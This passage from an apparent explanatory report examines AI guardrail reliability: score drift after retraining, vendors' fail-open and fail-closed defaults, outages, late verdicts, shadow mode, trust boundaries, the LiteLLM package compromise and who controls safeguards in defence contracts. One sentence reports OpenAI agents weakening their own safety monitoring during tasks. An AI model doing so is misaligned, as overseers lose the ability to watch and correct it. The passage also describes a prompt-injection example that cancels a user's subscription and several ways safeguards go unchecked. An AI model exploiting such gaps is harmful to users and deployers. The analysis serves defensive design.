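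Retraining can also change how texts rank against each other, which is worse than a shift in scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), about language models that grade texts, distinguishes such changes from updates that move every score equally. Recalibration can correct an equal shift, but no threshold will reproduce the old decisions once the ranking has changed. Shire and Kim's probes mostly kept their ranking, so recalibration may work less well for a retrained classifier than it did for those probes.

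Perspective API, a service that scored text for toxicity, is the best-known example of scores moving over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) reports that rescoring the same text changed the order of the language models in a public toxicity ranking, so the service must have changed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Gervais et al., 2026) blames silent retraining for making results from different times impossible to compare. The service has shut down, so nobody can recover or verify the old scores.

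A deployer who uses an outside text classifier can at least run the same check as Shire and Kim, by sending stored harmless prompts and counting the flags. The deployer can reset the threshold precisely only if the service returns fine-grained scores. OpenAI's moderation endpoint does, but with Microsoft's four severity levels, the deployer can only move the threshold by whole levels.

### What this means for the two views

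A probe is about as much a part of the product as a guardrail can be. It works on numbers the model produces anyway, so a request can't easily bypass it, and no gateway administrator can re-point it. But the provider can change what the probe blocks by improving the model. If the provider publishes nothing about the change, it can be a silent update, but not a silent swap, because the guardrail itself stays in place.

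The finding supports the product view's argument about test results, but it counts against the assumption that a check built into the model is stable. Recalibrating a probe requires access to the model's activations, which only the provider has when the model is hosted. The provider also knows when the update is coming. It is unclear how many providers recalibrate their probes for every release.

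Deployers who run their own probe on an open-weight model have access to both, but they can also change the probe's false-positive rate themselves by fine-tuning the model. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset meant to make models safer. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. They had predicted in a preregistration that the safety data would do more damage, and it did at all three training lengths, although each was a single run. A team that fine-tunes its model to be safer could therefore block far more harmless requests without changing its guardrail.

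On the separation view, a deployer who uses an independent text classifier can change models without making the input threshold meaningless. But the deployer is still exposed to updates to the classifier itself, and may not know when they will happen.

Combining probes with separate text classifiers gives some protection against both problems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) found that the two seem to pick up different signals, so together they were stronger than either alone. Using both might also help reveal drift. If a model update changes the probe's scores but the text classifier's scores for the same prompts stay the same, the two will start to disagree more often. To see this, the deployer or provider would have to record both scores, because a single combined score would hide which one had changed.

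## What happens when a guardrail fails or is switched off

A guardrail whose scores have drifted still returns a verdict, but sometimes no verdict arrives because the service is down, the network drops the call or the check takes too long. The product must then handle an unchecked message. It can fail open, which means letting the message through, or fail closed, which means refusing it. These are the usual meanings of the terms, though Shire and Kim use them differently.

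### One timed-out check

Suppose Ana asks the support chatbot about her child process while the moderation vendor is having trouble. The gateway sends her message to the vendor and starts a timer. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects to many guardrail vendors, waits 30 seconds by default for a response from Gray Swan, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*.

When the timer runs out, a gateway that fails open sends the message to the model as if the check had passed. Ana waits half a minute longer than usual and gets a good answer, with no sign that anything went wrong. If the check was also supposed to mask her email address, the model provider receives it unmasked.

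A gateway that fails closed returns an error, and the model never receives the message. Ana sees the deployer's error message. If the deployer uses the same text for blocked prompts, she may think her question broke a rule. *Guardrails*, the platform documentation of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a way to avoid this confusion. A failed check produces a violation in the category `provider_error` instead of one such as "Violent Crimes", so the deployer's code can tell a failed check from a blocked prompt.

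### Ten million requests a month

If the product gets 10 million requests a month and the check is available 99.9% of the time, the check will be unavailable for about 10,000 requests. The product lets those requests through unchecked if it fails open and refuses them if it fails closed.

To compare the two, suppose also that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the model refuses 80% of those by itself. The 10,000 requests then include 10 harmful ones, and the model would answer 2 of them. Failing closed prevents those 2 answers but also blocks 9,990 harmless requests, so it is worth doing only if one harmful answer is worse than refusing about 5,000 harmless requests. This is plausible if the answer gives instructions for a nerve agent, but much less so if it is a rude joke.

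Average availability understates the risk when failures cluster. An availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the failures were scattered at random, only 1 in 1,000 of an attacker's attempts would go unchecked, but during a single 43-minute outage, every attempt would.

Outages also tend to come when traffic is high, because a busy classifier is more likely to time out. If traffic is three times its usual level during those 43 minutes, the outage affects about 30,000 requests instead of 10,000. The vendor can still truthfully report 99.9% availability, measured by time. An attack can also cause the overload, which changes the comparison between the two policies. If a tenth of the requests during the outage are harmful, failing closed refuses only 45 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents.

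Retrying helps a lot with isolated failures. If each attempt fails independently 0.1% of the time, one retry reduces the 10,000 failures to about 10. During an outage, though, the second attempt reaches the same broken service and adds to its load. If half of the 10,000 failures are isolated and half come from an outage, one retry still leaves about 5,005. With a 30-second timeout on each attempt, Ana could also wait a minute before anything happened.

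A standby checker from a second vendor can cover an outage if the two don't fail together. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down for about 10 requests a month. This estimate doesn't hold if they share infrastructure. On 10 February 2026, Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, had errors on Workers AI, its platform for running models. According to IsDown's *Workers AI* (2026), a copy of the outage notice, the errors lasted about an hour and also affected Firewall for AI, Cloudflare's guardrail product, so a standby on the same platform might not have helped.

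If the product requires two checkers to approve every request and refuses whenever either one fails, refusals rise from about 10,000 to about 20,000.

A standby model may also classify the same text differently. Aleph Alpha lets operators use a model hosted by another company, OpenRouter, when its own safety classifier is unavailable. The usual classifier is Llama Guard 3, but the standby defaults to Llama Guard 4. Switching to the standby keeps the guardrail running during an outage, but it is an unannounced change if the operator tells no one.

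### What vendors do by default

In November 2025, TrueFoundry told developers that its gateway continued by default if a guardrail timed out, returned a server error or couldn't be reached. A year later, TrueFoundry asked deployers to choose a strategy for each guardrail. "Enforce" blocks the request if the guardrail fails, while "Enforce But Ignore On Error" lets it through. TrueFoundry calls the second option the "safest default" because it keeps the product available during an outage at the guardrail vendor, though most people would expect "safe" to mean something else in a guide to guardrails. A deployer who set up guardrails under the old rule should check which strategy they have now.

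OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its free Guardrails library uses similar wording. The default, "Fail-Safe Mode", treats a check that fails to run as one that found nothing wrong. The stricter option, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error. OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. With the default setting, a typo like this in the configuration could disable a check for every request until someone noticed.

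The gateway described in Routero's *Guardrails* also fails open by default, though the deployer can set each type of check to fail closed. Routero runs the checks inside the gateway, so it doesn't depend on an outside vendor for them. It logs every failure, but the log initially shows only blocked requests, so an administrator has to change the filter to find requests that went through because a check failed.

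Aleph Alpha fails closed by default. If a policy specifies the OpenRouter guardrail but the operator hasn't supplied its key, every check fails closed, and somebody will notice within minutes. NeuralTrust, which sells a guardrail that works with LiteLLM, has a fail-open option that instead lets traffic through whenever the guardrail service returns anything other than a successful reply, including when it rejects a key or receives too many requests. An expired key would then leave the product with no working guardrail, even if the vendor's service never went down. Traffic above the vendor's rate limit would also pass unchecked.

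Failing closed can turn a small mistake into an outage of the whole product. Aleph Alpha warns operators to upgrade its guardrail server before the software that calls it. If they upgrade the calling software first, every request that needs a check fails.

A gateway may handle failures differently depending on the guardrail and the type of failure. LiteLLM lets requests through by default if Gray Swan fails, but according to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, it blocks them if Vigil Guard can't be reached. It also blocks them by default if XecGuard, a third vendor's guardrail, fails. With Fiddler, another vendor, requests fail closed if LiteLLM can't reach the service, but the default is to fail open if Fiddler is reachable and one of its internal checks times out.

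| Guardrail | Default when the check fails |
|---|---|
| TrueFoundry, November 2025 | Open |
| TrueFoundry, November 2026 | The deployer chooses |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Open |
| Routero | Open |
| Aleph Alpha | Closed |
| Gray Swan on LiteLLM | Open |
| Vigil Guard or XecGuard on LiteLLM | Closed |
| Fiddler on LiteLLM | Closed if unreachable, open if an internal check fails |

Replacing one guardrail with another can therefore change what happens in an outage, even if both classify every test prompt the same way. If a deployer moved from Vigil Guard to Gray Swan and kept the default settings, their product would go from refusing unchecked requests to allowing them.

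### The signal from Microsoft's filter

Microsoft's built-in filter on Azure also fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, Microsoft returns the unfiltered answer with the usual success code, 200, and a normal-looking finish reason. The only sign of the failure is an error in the `content_filter_results` object, with the code `content_filter_error` and a message that the contents are not filtered.

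Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. A deployer who does so can make the product fail closed by withholding the answer. This works well when the answer arrives in one piece, but it doesn't help if the application streams the text and the user has already seen it when the error arrives.

Code that checks for the error may still miss it. Microsoft's *content filter*, a topic page on its community forum, includes a post by a developer who wanted to block a Cantonese term for self-harm. The developer's blocklist worked on prompts, but the answers kept coming back unfiltered. In the response the developer posted, from January 2025, the error was in a field called `content_filter_result`, while `content_filter_results`, with a final "s", was empty. Microsoft now tells developers to look in the field with the "s", so code that checked only there would have missed the error. This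 is one report, and Microsoft may have fixed the field since.

### Outages on record

Vendors publicly report some guardrail outages. On 27 October 2026 at 16:31 UTC, Cloudflare began investigating intermittent failures in the part of its AI Security for Apps product that detects unsafe topics. Three minutes later, it had identified the issue and was working on a fix (Cloudflare, *Issues with AI Security for Apps*, 2026). In those first updates, Cloudflare gave no cause, reported no harm, and did not specify whether affected requests went through or returned an error. The incident is evidence that such detection can fail, but it does not establish that anyone received a dangerous answer.

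Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026) reproduces a Cloudflare notice from 26 May about an earlier incident, with a clearer description of what went wrong. For 21 minutes, Cloudflare was investigating a failure to scan certain prompts correctly for data loss prevention, which stops confidential information from leaving a company. Cloudflare classed the incident as minor, and 21 minutes is well within the 43 minutes a month that 99.9% availability allows. But restoring the scanner doesn't recover any data that left a company during those 21 minutes.

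A separate guardrail service can also become unreachable. Cisco's *Network Connectivity Issue in eu-central-1* (2026) describes a network problem in one European region that affected its guardrail product, AI Defense. Cisco started investigating on the afternoon of 7 May, put a fix in place less than three hours later, and closed the incident a day after that. The problem affected both the API and the management portal. If customers manage their guardrail settings through that portal, some may have been unable to change them while the API was also affected.

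Some failures produce no error, so neither failure policy applies. During Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, many websites failed closed, returning errors. Email kept arriving, but Cloudflare (2025) reports that its spam detection became less accurate because it had temporarily lost one of its data sources. Cloudflare observed no critical impact on customers. An AI guardrail could deteriorate in the same way. It would keep returning verdicts, so the gateway would not detect a failure.

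### Verdicts that arrive too late

A guardrail can also work correctly but detect a problem too late to prevent harm. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run in parallel with the model by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tools by the time a guardrail flags the input.

Suppose a support chatbot can cancel subscriptions, and someone pastes in a message with hidden instructions to cancel Ana's. The model takes 400 milliseconds to call the cancellation tool, while the guardrail, running at the same time, takes 700 to recognise the attack (invented figures). The toolkit stops the model when the guardrail flags the attack, but Ana's subscription was cancelled 300 milliseconds earlier. In blocking mode, the model wouldn't start until the guardrail had finished, so Ana would keep her subscription, but every user would wait up to 700 milliseconds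 longer.

Another remedy is to check the tool call itself. TrueFoundry checks prompts in parallel with the model, but it finishes its tool checks before the tool runs. OpenAI also lets developers attach guardrails that run on each tool call, but these cover only functions that developers define themselves, not built-in tools such as the one that runs shell commands. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the last, so a developer who relies on those alone can leave the agents in between unchecked.

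As a compromise, LiteLLM offers a mode in which the check runs alongside the model, but the gateway holds the answer until the check finishes. The user can't see unchecked text and waits only as long as the slower of the two takes. The gateway also holds back tool calls that the deployer's application would carry out, but it can't stop tools that the model provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, because they run before the answer reaches the gateway.

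A product that streams its answers can either show text immediately or check the whole answer first. Cloudflare collects the whole streamed answer before scanning it for confidential data, which removes the main benefit of streaming. Microsoft announced an asynchronous filter for Azure that returns text immediately instead of buffering it first.

Aleph Alpha also sends text out immediately, but only if the deployer has explicitly accepted the risk. Otherwise it rejects requests for streamed answers. It checks each part of the answer once that part is complete, by which time the user has already received it. A check by its language-model classifier takes half a second to two seconds, so at an assumed 50 tokens a second, the user could receive another 25 to 100 tokens before the check ends. If the text fails the check, Aleph Alpha stops the stream and sends an error, but it can't take back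 what is already on the screen.

### Switching it off on purpose

Many guardrails can be switched off, usually for good reasons. Slack, the workplace messaging service, has three settings for the content safety filters on its AI features. "Default" is meant to block attacks on the model, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" is also meant to stop people from profiling colleagues, for example by performance. "None" removes these filters but leaves Slack's other guardrails on, including its protection against phishing links. A company might choose "None" because the filters keep blocking its security team's searches.

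Workspace owners and administrators can change the setting in a few clicks. The change applies to Slack's AI assistant, AI search and the tool that builds automated workflows. A colleague who asked the assistant the same question before and after the change could get different treatment without knowing that the setting had changed.

Shadow mode, in which a guardrail records its verdicts but doesn't act on them, is a less obvious way of switching it off. TrueFoundry calls this mode "Audit", Routero calls it "Monitor", and LiteLLM has a similar option for the Lakera guardrail. It is the right way to try out a new guardrail, and TrueFoundry recommends starting with it. But a team may never turn on blocking afterwards, or may return to shadow mode to stop complaints and then forget about it. The log will keep filling with violations, which can make the guardrail look effective. Routero reduces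 this risk by marking the violations it only recorded and counting them separately from those it acted on.

Aleph Alpha's off-switch is harder for other software to detect. If an operator disables guardrails entirely, the service still responds to each check request by reporting that the text is safe. The response has a field for whether a check took place, but Aleph Alpha sets it to false only when no checks are configured for that stage. A program calling the service probably couldn't tell a message that passed the checks from one that was never checked.

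Azure customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off its filter, and only customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. This stops a careless or malicious customer from simply turning the filter off, but a small company with a legitimate need, such as analysing reports of violence, may be unable to apply. Yet whenever the filter is down, that company's requests go through unfiltered without approval.

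AI agents can also weaken a safeguard. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Which uses should fail open

Failing open makes the most sense where a bad answer does little harm and people need the service. A shop's chatbot that helps customers find a jacket shouldn't stop working because a profanity filter has timed out. The model's own refusals still apply, and the shop can store the unchecked conversations and run the filter over them later.

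Failing closed is most justified when an action is hard to undo. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of authorised cybersecurity agents to check each sensitive action before it runs, and to fail closed if the review times out or is unavailable. This advice is compatible with Bianco's complaint that refusals slow down defenders, as long as the deployer treats reading and acting differently. While the reviewer is down, an agent can go on explaining a suspicious log file, but it shouldn't run an exploit against a live server.

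Masking personal data belongs with the irreversible actions, because once Ana's email address has reached the model provider, no later check can recall it. Routero promises that masked personal data never leaves the customer's gateway, but its checks fail open by default, so if the masking software failed, the data would apparently be sent unmasked. A deployer who relies on that promise should set this check to fail closed.

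Help with weapons is so harmful that a provider could reasonably refuse thousands of harmless requests to prevent one dangerous answer. But if a first check that needs little compute still works during an outage, the provider can refuse only the requests that check finds suspicious, or send them to a weaker model.

Neither policy works well for a service for people in distress. If its self-harm check fails, sending an unchecked answer could be dangerous, but so could showing an error message. The deployer can instead send a fixed reply, prepared in advance, with a crisis line number.

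Most products combine several of these uses, so one policy for the whole product is usually a mistake. Routero lets deployers set the policy for each type of check, TrueFoundry for each guardrail, and Aleph Alpha for each application. The shop could let its chatbot keep talking when the profanity filter fails, but stop it from issuing refunds when the refund check fails. Before launch, the shop can test this by pointing each check at an address that never responds and then asking the chatbot for a jacket and a refund.

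## What changes when a guardrail crosses a trust boundary

A trust boundary is a line across which data or control passes to a party or system with different permissions and duties. Suppose the company behind Ana's chatbot moves its guardrail across one by running its moderation vendor's classifier on its own machines, because the vendor has had too many outages. Ana's message gets the same score as before, but the vendor no longer receives her email address, can no longer repair the classifier overnight, and no longer has a record of what the classifier flagged.

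Moving a guardrail across a trust boundary can change who holds the prompts and answers, the credentials (keys that let one service call another), the power to change the rules, the logs and the legal duties. The table shows what usually happens to each in three common moves.

| What can move | Provider's endpoint to deployer | Deployer to outside vendor | One hosting platform to another |
|---|---|---|---|
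| Prompts and answers | The deployer checks them itself, but the provider of a hosted model still receives them | The vendor also receives the text it checks | The new host receives them, and for some models the model's developer does too |
| Credentials | A check in the deployer's own code needs no extra key | The deployer or its gateway holds one more key | The deployer needs new keys and should cancel the old ones |
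| Power to change rules | The deployer decides when anything changes | The deployer sets the policy, and the vendor retrains the classifier | The new host's defaults replace the old host's |
| Logs | The deployer keeps them, and the provider may lose sight of repeated abuse | The vendor may hold some of them | Old records stay with the old host |
| Legal duties | The deployer takes over upkeep from the provider | The vendor handles personal data under a new contract | The terms change, and sometimes the company that processes the data does too |

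An organization can control what a guardrail blocks without controlling who receives the data. A hospital that runs its own guardrail in front of a hosted model decides what to block, but the model's provider still receives every prompt that passes. To keep patients' names from the provider, the hospital has to remove them from the prompts first or run the model itself.

### The same model on OpenAI and on Azure

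Suppose a company's chatbot runs on OpenAI's API, and its code sends each message to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and blocks anything flagged. If the company switches to the same model on Azure, every prompt and answer will also go through Microsoft's default filter, which OpenAI's API doesn't have.

The company can keep its old moderation call, because OpenAI's endpoint will score text regardless of where the company's model runs. But then both Microsoft and OpenAI receive Ana's messages, and the company still has to manage an OpenAI key.

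If the product dropped the call to OpenAI's moderation service because Azure already has a filter, it would stop flagging questions about shoplifting. OpenAI's `illicit` category covers shoplifting, but none of Microsoft's four categories does. The model might still refuse to answer such questions.

The move can also produce new false positives. To show developers how to handle a blocked request, Microsoft uses a sentence about chopping tomatoes to practise "knife skills". The sentence may be only a placeholder, but a cookery site should probably test its recipes before moving to Azure. It should also check that its code can tell the 400 error Azure returns for a blocked prompt from other 400 errors. If the code reports them all as faults, users will think the site is broken.

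Moving from Azure to OpenAI is riskier because nothing obvious breaks. The application still checks for blocked requests but no longer finds any, and the deployer may mistake the drop in errors for an improvement. It may not realise that changing hosts also removed a guardrail, and its users probably don't know about either change.

Azure customers create a custom filter within one resource, a container for their models and settings, and then attach it to particular deployments. A company that opens a second resource in another region should check that its custom filter is there too. According to Microsoft, the default filter threshold is medium for text models and low, which is stricter, for image models.

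### Claude in Microsoft's catalogue

A deployer can cross a trust boundary without leaving the platform. Foundry, the part of Azure where customers choose and run models, offers Claude alongside OpenAI's models. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that customers use Azure's login, billing and governance for Claude, and can pay for it with money already committed to Azure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* shows that even the address that receives the prompts is on a Microsoft domain.

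The contract is different, though. Customers accept Anthropic's terms, and Microsoft states that Anthropic, not Microsoft, is the processor of their data. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2026), the company's support forum, the processing runs on infrastructure the model provider manages, and the provider's terms govern how long it keeps data. When a customer, Tanasa (2026), asked about training, a Microsoft moderator replied that Anthropic doesn't train on these prompts and outputs by default. A deployer who switches from a GPT model to Claude in the same portal therefore changes which company processes Ana's messages.

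It is less clear whether Microsoft's default filter still checks them. Three pieces of evidence suggest that it doesn't:

- In the forum thread that Jonathan started, an AI-generated answer drawing on Microsoft's documentation limits guardrails on models to those "sold directly by Azure". Microsoft puts Claude outside that group.
- Microsoft's sample template for deploying a model with a content filter accepts nine publishers, and Anthropic isn't one of them. The template belongs to the older version of the portal and may be out of date.
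- Microsoft warns that filtering isn't available for certain model types, even among deployments that normally get the default.

None of this settles whether Microsoft's filter applies to Claude, but a deployer can check in a few minutes by sending Claude a prompt that the filter blocks for a GPT model. A 400 error from the content filter would show that the filter is on, while an ordinary reply, including a polite refusal, would suggest that it isn't. The same test is worth running before a move to Google's cloud, where deployers configure Model Armor through templates.

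Without Microsoft's filter, Claude would still have its trained refusals and probably Anthropic's own classifiers. But these don't necessarily block the same things as Microsoft's filter, and the deployer can't adjust them through Microsoft's settings. To filter by Microsoft's categories, the deployer can call Azure AI Content Safety from its own code.

Deployers can use Microsoft's classifiers by calling Content Safety themselves or through Foundry Guardrails, but the two aren't interchangeable. In April 2026 a Microsoft moderator explained that Foundry Guardrails lacked image moderation and custom categories, which customers can train themselves, but could automatically check an agent's tool calls and their results. A deployer that switched from Content Safety to Foundry Guardrails would save some code but could lose a category it had trained for its own product.

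### Scores that arrive with the answer

In 2026 OpenAI began letting developers request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer, which moves part of the guardrail from the deployer towards the provider. Ana's message then goes to OpenAI once instead of twice, and there is no separate moderation call that could fail.

Only the scoring moves across the trust boundary; the deployer's application still has to read the scores and decide whether to show the answer. The scores arrive with the finished answer, so the application can't use them to keep a harmful prompt from the model, and by then the model may have used a tool on OpenAI's servers.

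The scores also leave out a tool's name and description. They cover what the model sends to the tool and what the tool sends back, if these appear in the conversation. If another company supplies the tool, hateful text in its description would go unscored.

If a moderation step fails, the response can contain an error where the scores should be. OpenAI's sample code stops when this happens. Developers who write their own version need to do the same, or the application may show an unchecked answer.

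The combined request also ties the check to OpenAI's models, so the product loses the check if the gateway switches to another company's model during an outage. A separate call to the moderation endpoint could still work if the outage affected only the models.

The option is a clear improvement for a small chatbot that would otherwise have no moderation, but a weaker choice for an agent whose tools run on OpenAI's servers.

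### Sending text to an outside vendor

LiteLLM lists around fifty guardrails that its gateway can run, most of them from outside companies. Adding one is often easy, but the guardrails differ a lot in what data they receive and who controls them.

A deployer using the vendor Airia, for example, sets its rules in Airia's product, and the gateway enforces them. RepelloAI, another vendor, also keeps the rules in its own dashboard. A colleague with access to that dashboard can change what the chatbot blocks without touching the gateway, and a review of the gateway's settings would not show the change.

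The logs can also end up with an outside company. LiteLLM's integration with Microsoft Agent 365 sends Microsoft every tool call an agent makes through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Microsoft returns a verdict and records the call under the signed-in user's name. This could be useful in an investigation, but it also gives Microsoft a record of what each employee asked an agent to do.

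A guardrail in a gateway may also check only some of the traffic that passes through. LiteLLM's current integration with the vendor Lakera supports only the Chat Completions format for calling a model, not others such as OpenAI's newer Responses format. A developer who switched an application from Chat Completions to Responses could therefore lose Lakera's checks without changing any guardrail setting, and should test whether they still run.

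Some designs keep more of the text on the deployer's own systems. LLM Shield Proxy replaces personal data with realistic stand-ins before the prompt reaches the model, then restores the originals in the reply. The originals stay in the deployer's installation. LiteLLM has a built-in guardrail that sends prompts containing sensitive data to a model on the deployer's premises. With that guardrail, Ana's email address would stay inside the company, but a different model would answer her, and its answer might be worse.

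A guardrail can also get a new owner without the deployer doing anything, if another company buys the vendor. The deployer's code can keep calling the same address with the same key, but the new owner might move the data to another country, merge the service with its own, or replace the contract at the next renewal. It may also do none of these things, so the sale alone isn't evidence that the guardrail has changed.

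LiteLLM's list describes what each guardrail does but not who owns the vendors, so a deployer has to find that out for itself. The best time to deal with this is before signing, because the contract can require notice of a new owner, storage location or subcontractor, and give the deployer time to leave and have its data deleted.

### One gateway, many keys

A gateway concentrates several of these risks because one system handles every application's prompts and often its keys. If a company has forty applications with separate keys, a thief who breaks into one gets one key, whereas breaking into a gateway they all share could expose all their prompts and any keys it holds. But a gateway also means that the applications never need to hold the providers' keys, and the company can replace them all in one place.

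Attackers compromised software of this kind on 24 March 2026, when they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines where it ran. OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the same two versions as affected.

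LiteLLM believes the attack on its gateway began with Trivy, a security scanner it used while preparing its releases.

It is uncertain how long the packages were available. LiteLLM estimates about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for the English health service, puts PyPI's quarantine of them at 13:38, almost three hours after that start. LiteLLM told people to check anything they had installed up to 16:00. A company looking for affected machines should use the longest of these periods.

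LiteLLM advised anyone who had run either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. That could be a lot of work for a company whose gateway held keys to a dozen providers. Some companies may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other software, such as a framework for building agents, could install it automatically.

LiteLLM's notice is about stolen secrets, and doesn't report that the attackers changed any guardrail's decisions. But someone with a stolen model key may be able to bypass the gateway's guardrails by calling the model directly, at the deployer's expense.

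Customers who used LiteLLM's cloud service or its official Docker image (a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs) were not affected. The image specifies exact versions of its components, so it didn't include the malicious release. Using a pinned snapshot instead of a moving alias gives the same protection.

In response, LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant security team and paused new releases. It compared earlier releases with the original source code and published checksums, short codes that let users confirm that their files match the published ones. On 30 March it announced version 1.83.0, built through a new release process with stronger separation between its stages. It now signs its Docker images so that customers can check where they came from.

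A signature helps a deployer reject a gateway that somebody else has altered, but it doesn't show that the gateway's current rules are the ones the deployer tested. For example, an administrator can switch off a guardrail in a genuine copy of LiteLLM.

### Who controls the safeguards in US defence work

The dispute over control is most serious in military deployments, where the customer may run a secret network that the provider can't see into. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work. It published the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

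OpenAI claims "full discretion over our safety stack", the safeguards around its models. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and some of its security-cleared staff stay involved. It says it isn't supplying "guardrails off" models, and that this arrangement will let it check independently that the department respects its limits.

Those limits include a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language OpenAI published is narrower, barring the model from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the cloud-only design rules out fully autonomous weapons anyway, because they would need a model on the device. But where the company's limits go further than its contract, the safeguards have to enforce them, so an unannounced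 change to a classifier could matter as much as a change to the contract.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the safeguards may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because they can stop a forbidden use as it happens. A contract dispute could take months or years to resolve, and the harm would already be done.

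She objects that the contract also permits "all lawful purposes", and that nothing OpenAI has published settles what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful use. She infers the department's likely answer from a January memo in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the government tolerates the safeguards but may not be bound by them.

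Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* asks whether OpenAI would really refuse if the Pentagon told it to remove a safeguard. The question is fair, because the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the use of Claude, but the article doesn't show that OpenAI has given way.

A document released in September raised similar doubts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract amendment that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, the news site that published the article, obtained the amendment through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI says that the amendment was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it.

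The evidence conflicts on whether the clause survived. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A separate document shows that both sides signed some version of the amendment on 6 February, three weeks before the classified agreement. Outsiders can't settle the question without the full signed text.

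The request matters even if OpenAI turned it down, because full control of the classifiers doesn't determine how often the model itself refuses. A provider could keep every classifier in place but supply a model trained to refuse less, which would leave more for the classifiers to catch.

Google appears to have accepted less control than OpenAI claims to have. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Fortune (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner condemning the deal for this and because Google "can't veto usage". If these accounts are right, Google may operate the guardrail, but its customer can decide how strict it is.

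Anthropic describes a third arrangement in a court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It argues that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, Anthropic cannot see how the department uses it, has no technical means of controlling it and has no "kill switch". It adds that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. Anthropic had a strong reason to emphasise this, since it was fighting the claim that it posed a risk to military supply chains, and these limits would keep it from sabotaging Claude in the middle of an operation. But they would also make it very hard for Anthropic to enforce its own ban on mass surveillance, because it couldn't detect or stop a forbidden use.

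### Local control against upkeep

The Pentagon has understandable reasons for wanting control over the classifiers. If OpenAI can update them at any time, a request that worked in the morning could fail in the afternoon, perhaps during an operation. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's contract partly because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling the system during an operation. OpenAI's power over the classifiers seems to bring back some of that risk.

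A hospital or a bank can make a similar argument for running the guardrail itself. Confidential text can then stay on its own machines, and the institution decides when the rules change.

Repairs are slower, though, when customers install updates themselves, as with any pinned version. If each customer takes two weeks to test an update, a new jailbreak keeps working for at least two weeks, and much longer for a customer who forgets to install it. A provider that runs the guardrail can also notice someone trying the same attack through several customers' products, whereas each customer sees only its own traffic.

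OpenAI leans towards keeping this oversight. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, reports that the company now monitors its frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings. It would be hard to extend that monitoring to a customer's sealed network without giving up some of the privacy the customer wanted the network for.

As a compromise, the provider could send signed updates for the customer to test and install by an agreed deadline, with a faster route for emergencies. The customer would keep the prompts and report only the number of flags and the version in use. This would work for a bank that wants to follow the rules, but less well against a customer who wants to get around them, because that customer could report one version and run another.

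For most products, who runs a check should depend on what it is for. The deployer should mask personal data and enforce a shop's refund rules. Checks against help with weapons are better run by the provider, since a deployer may lack the expertise to maintain them and some customers may want them removed.

Defence work doesn't fit this division well. The military has the best case for keeping its prompts secret and the most power to overrule a supplier. A provider that wants its limits to hold there has to run the check itself or get technical proof of what the customer is running, rather than rely on a promise in a contract.

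## How a changed guardrail can be detected or its use proved

All deployers can keep a record of what happened to each request, and few need technical proof of what another company is running. Without that record, a deployer who hears in June that its chatbot has become stricter can't tell whether it changed in May or was always that strict.

### What to record on each request

For Ana's message, the record should contain the time, the guardrail's name and version, the version of the deployer's own policy (its thresholds and rules), the verdict and any scores, any error from the check, and the name of the model that answered. It doesn't need the message itself.

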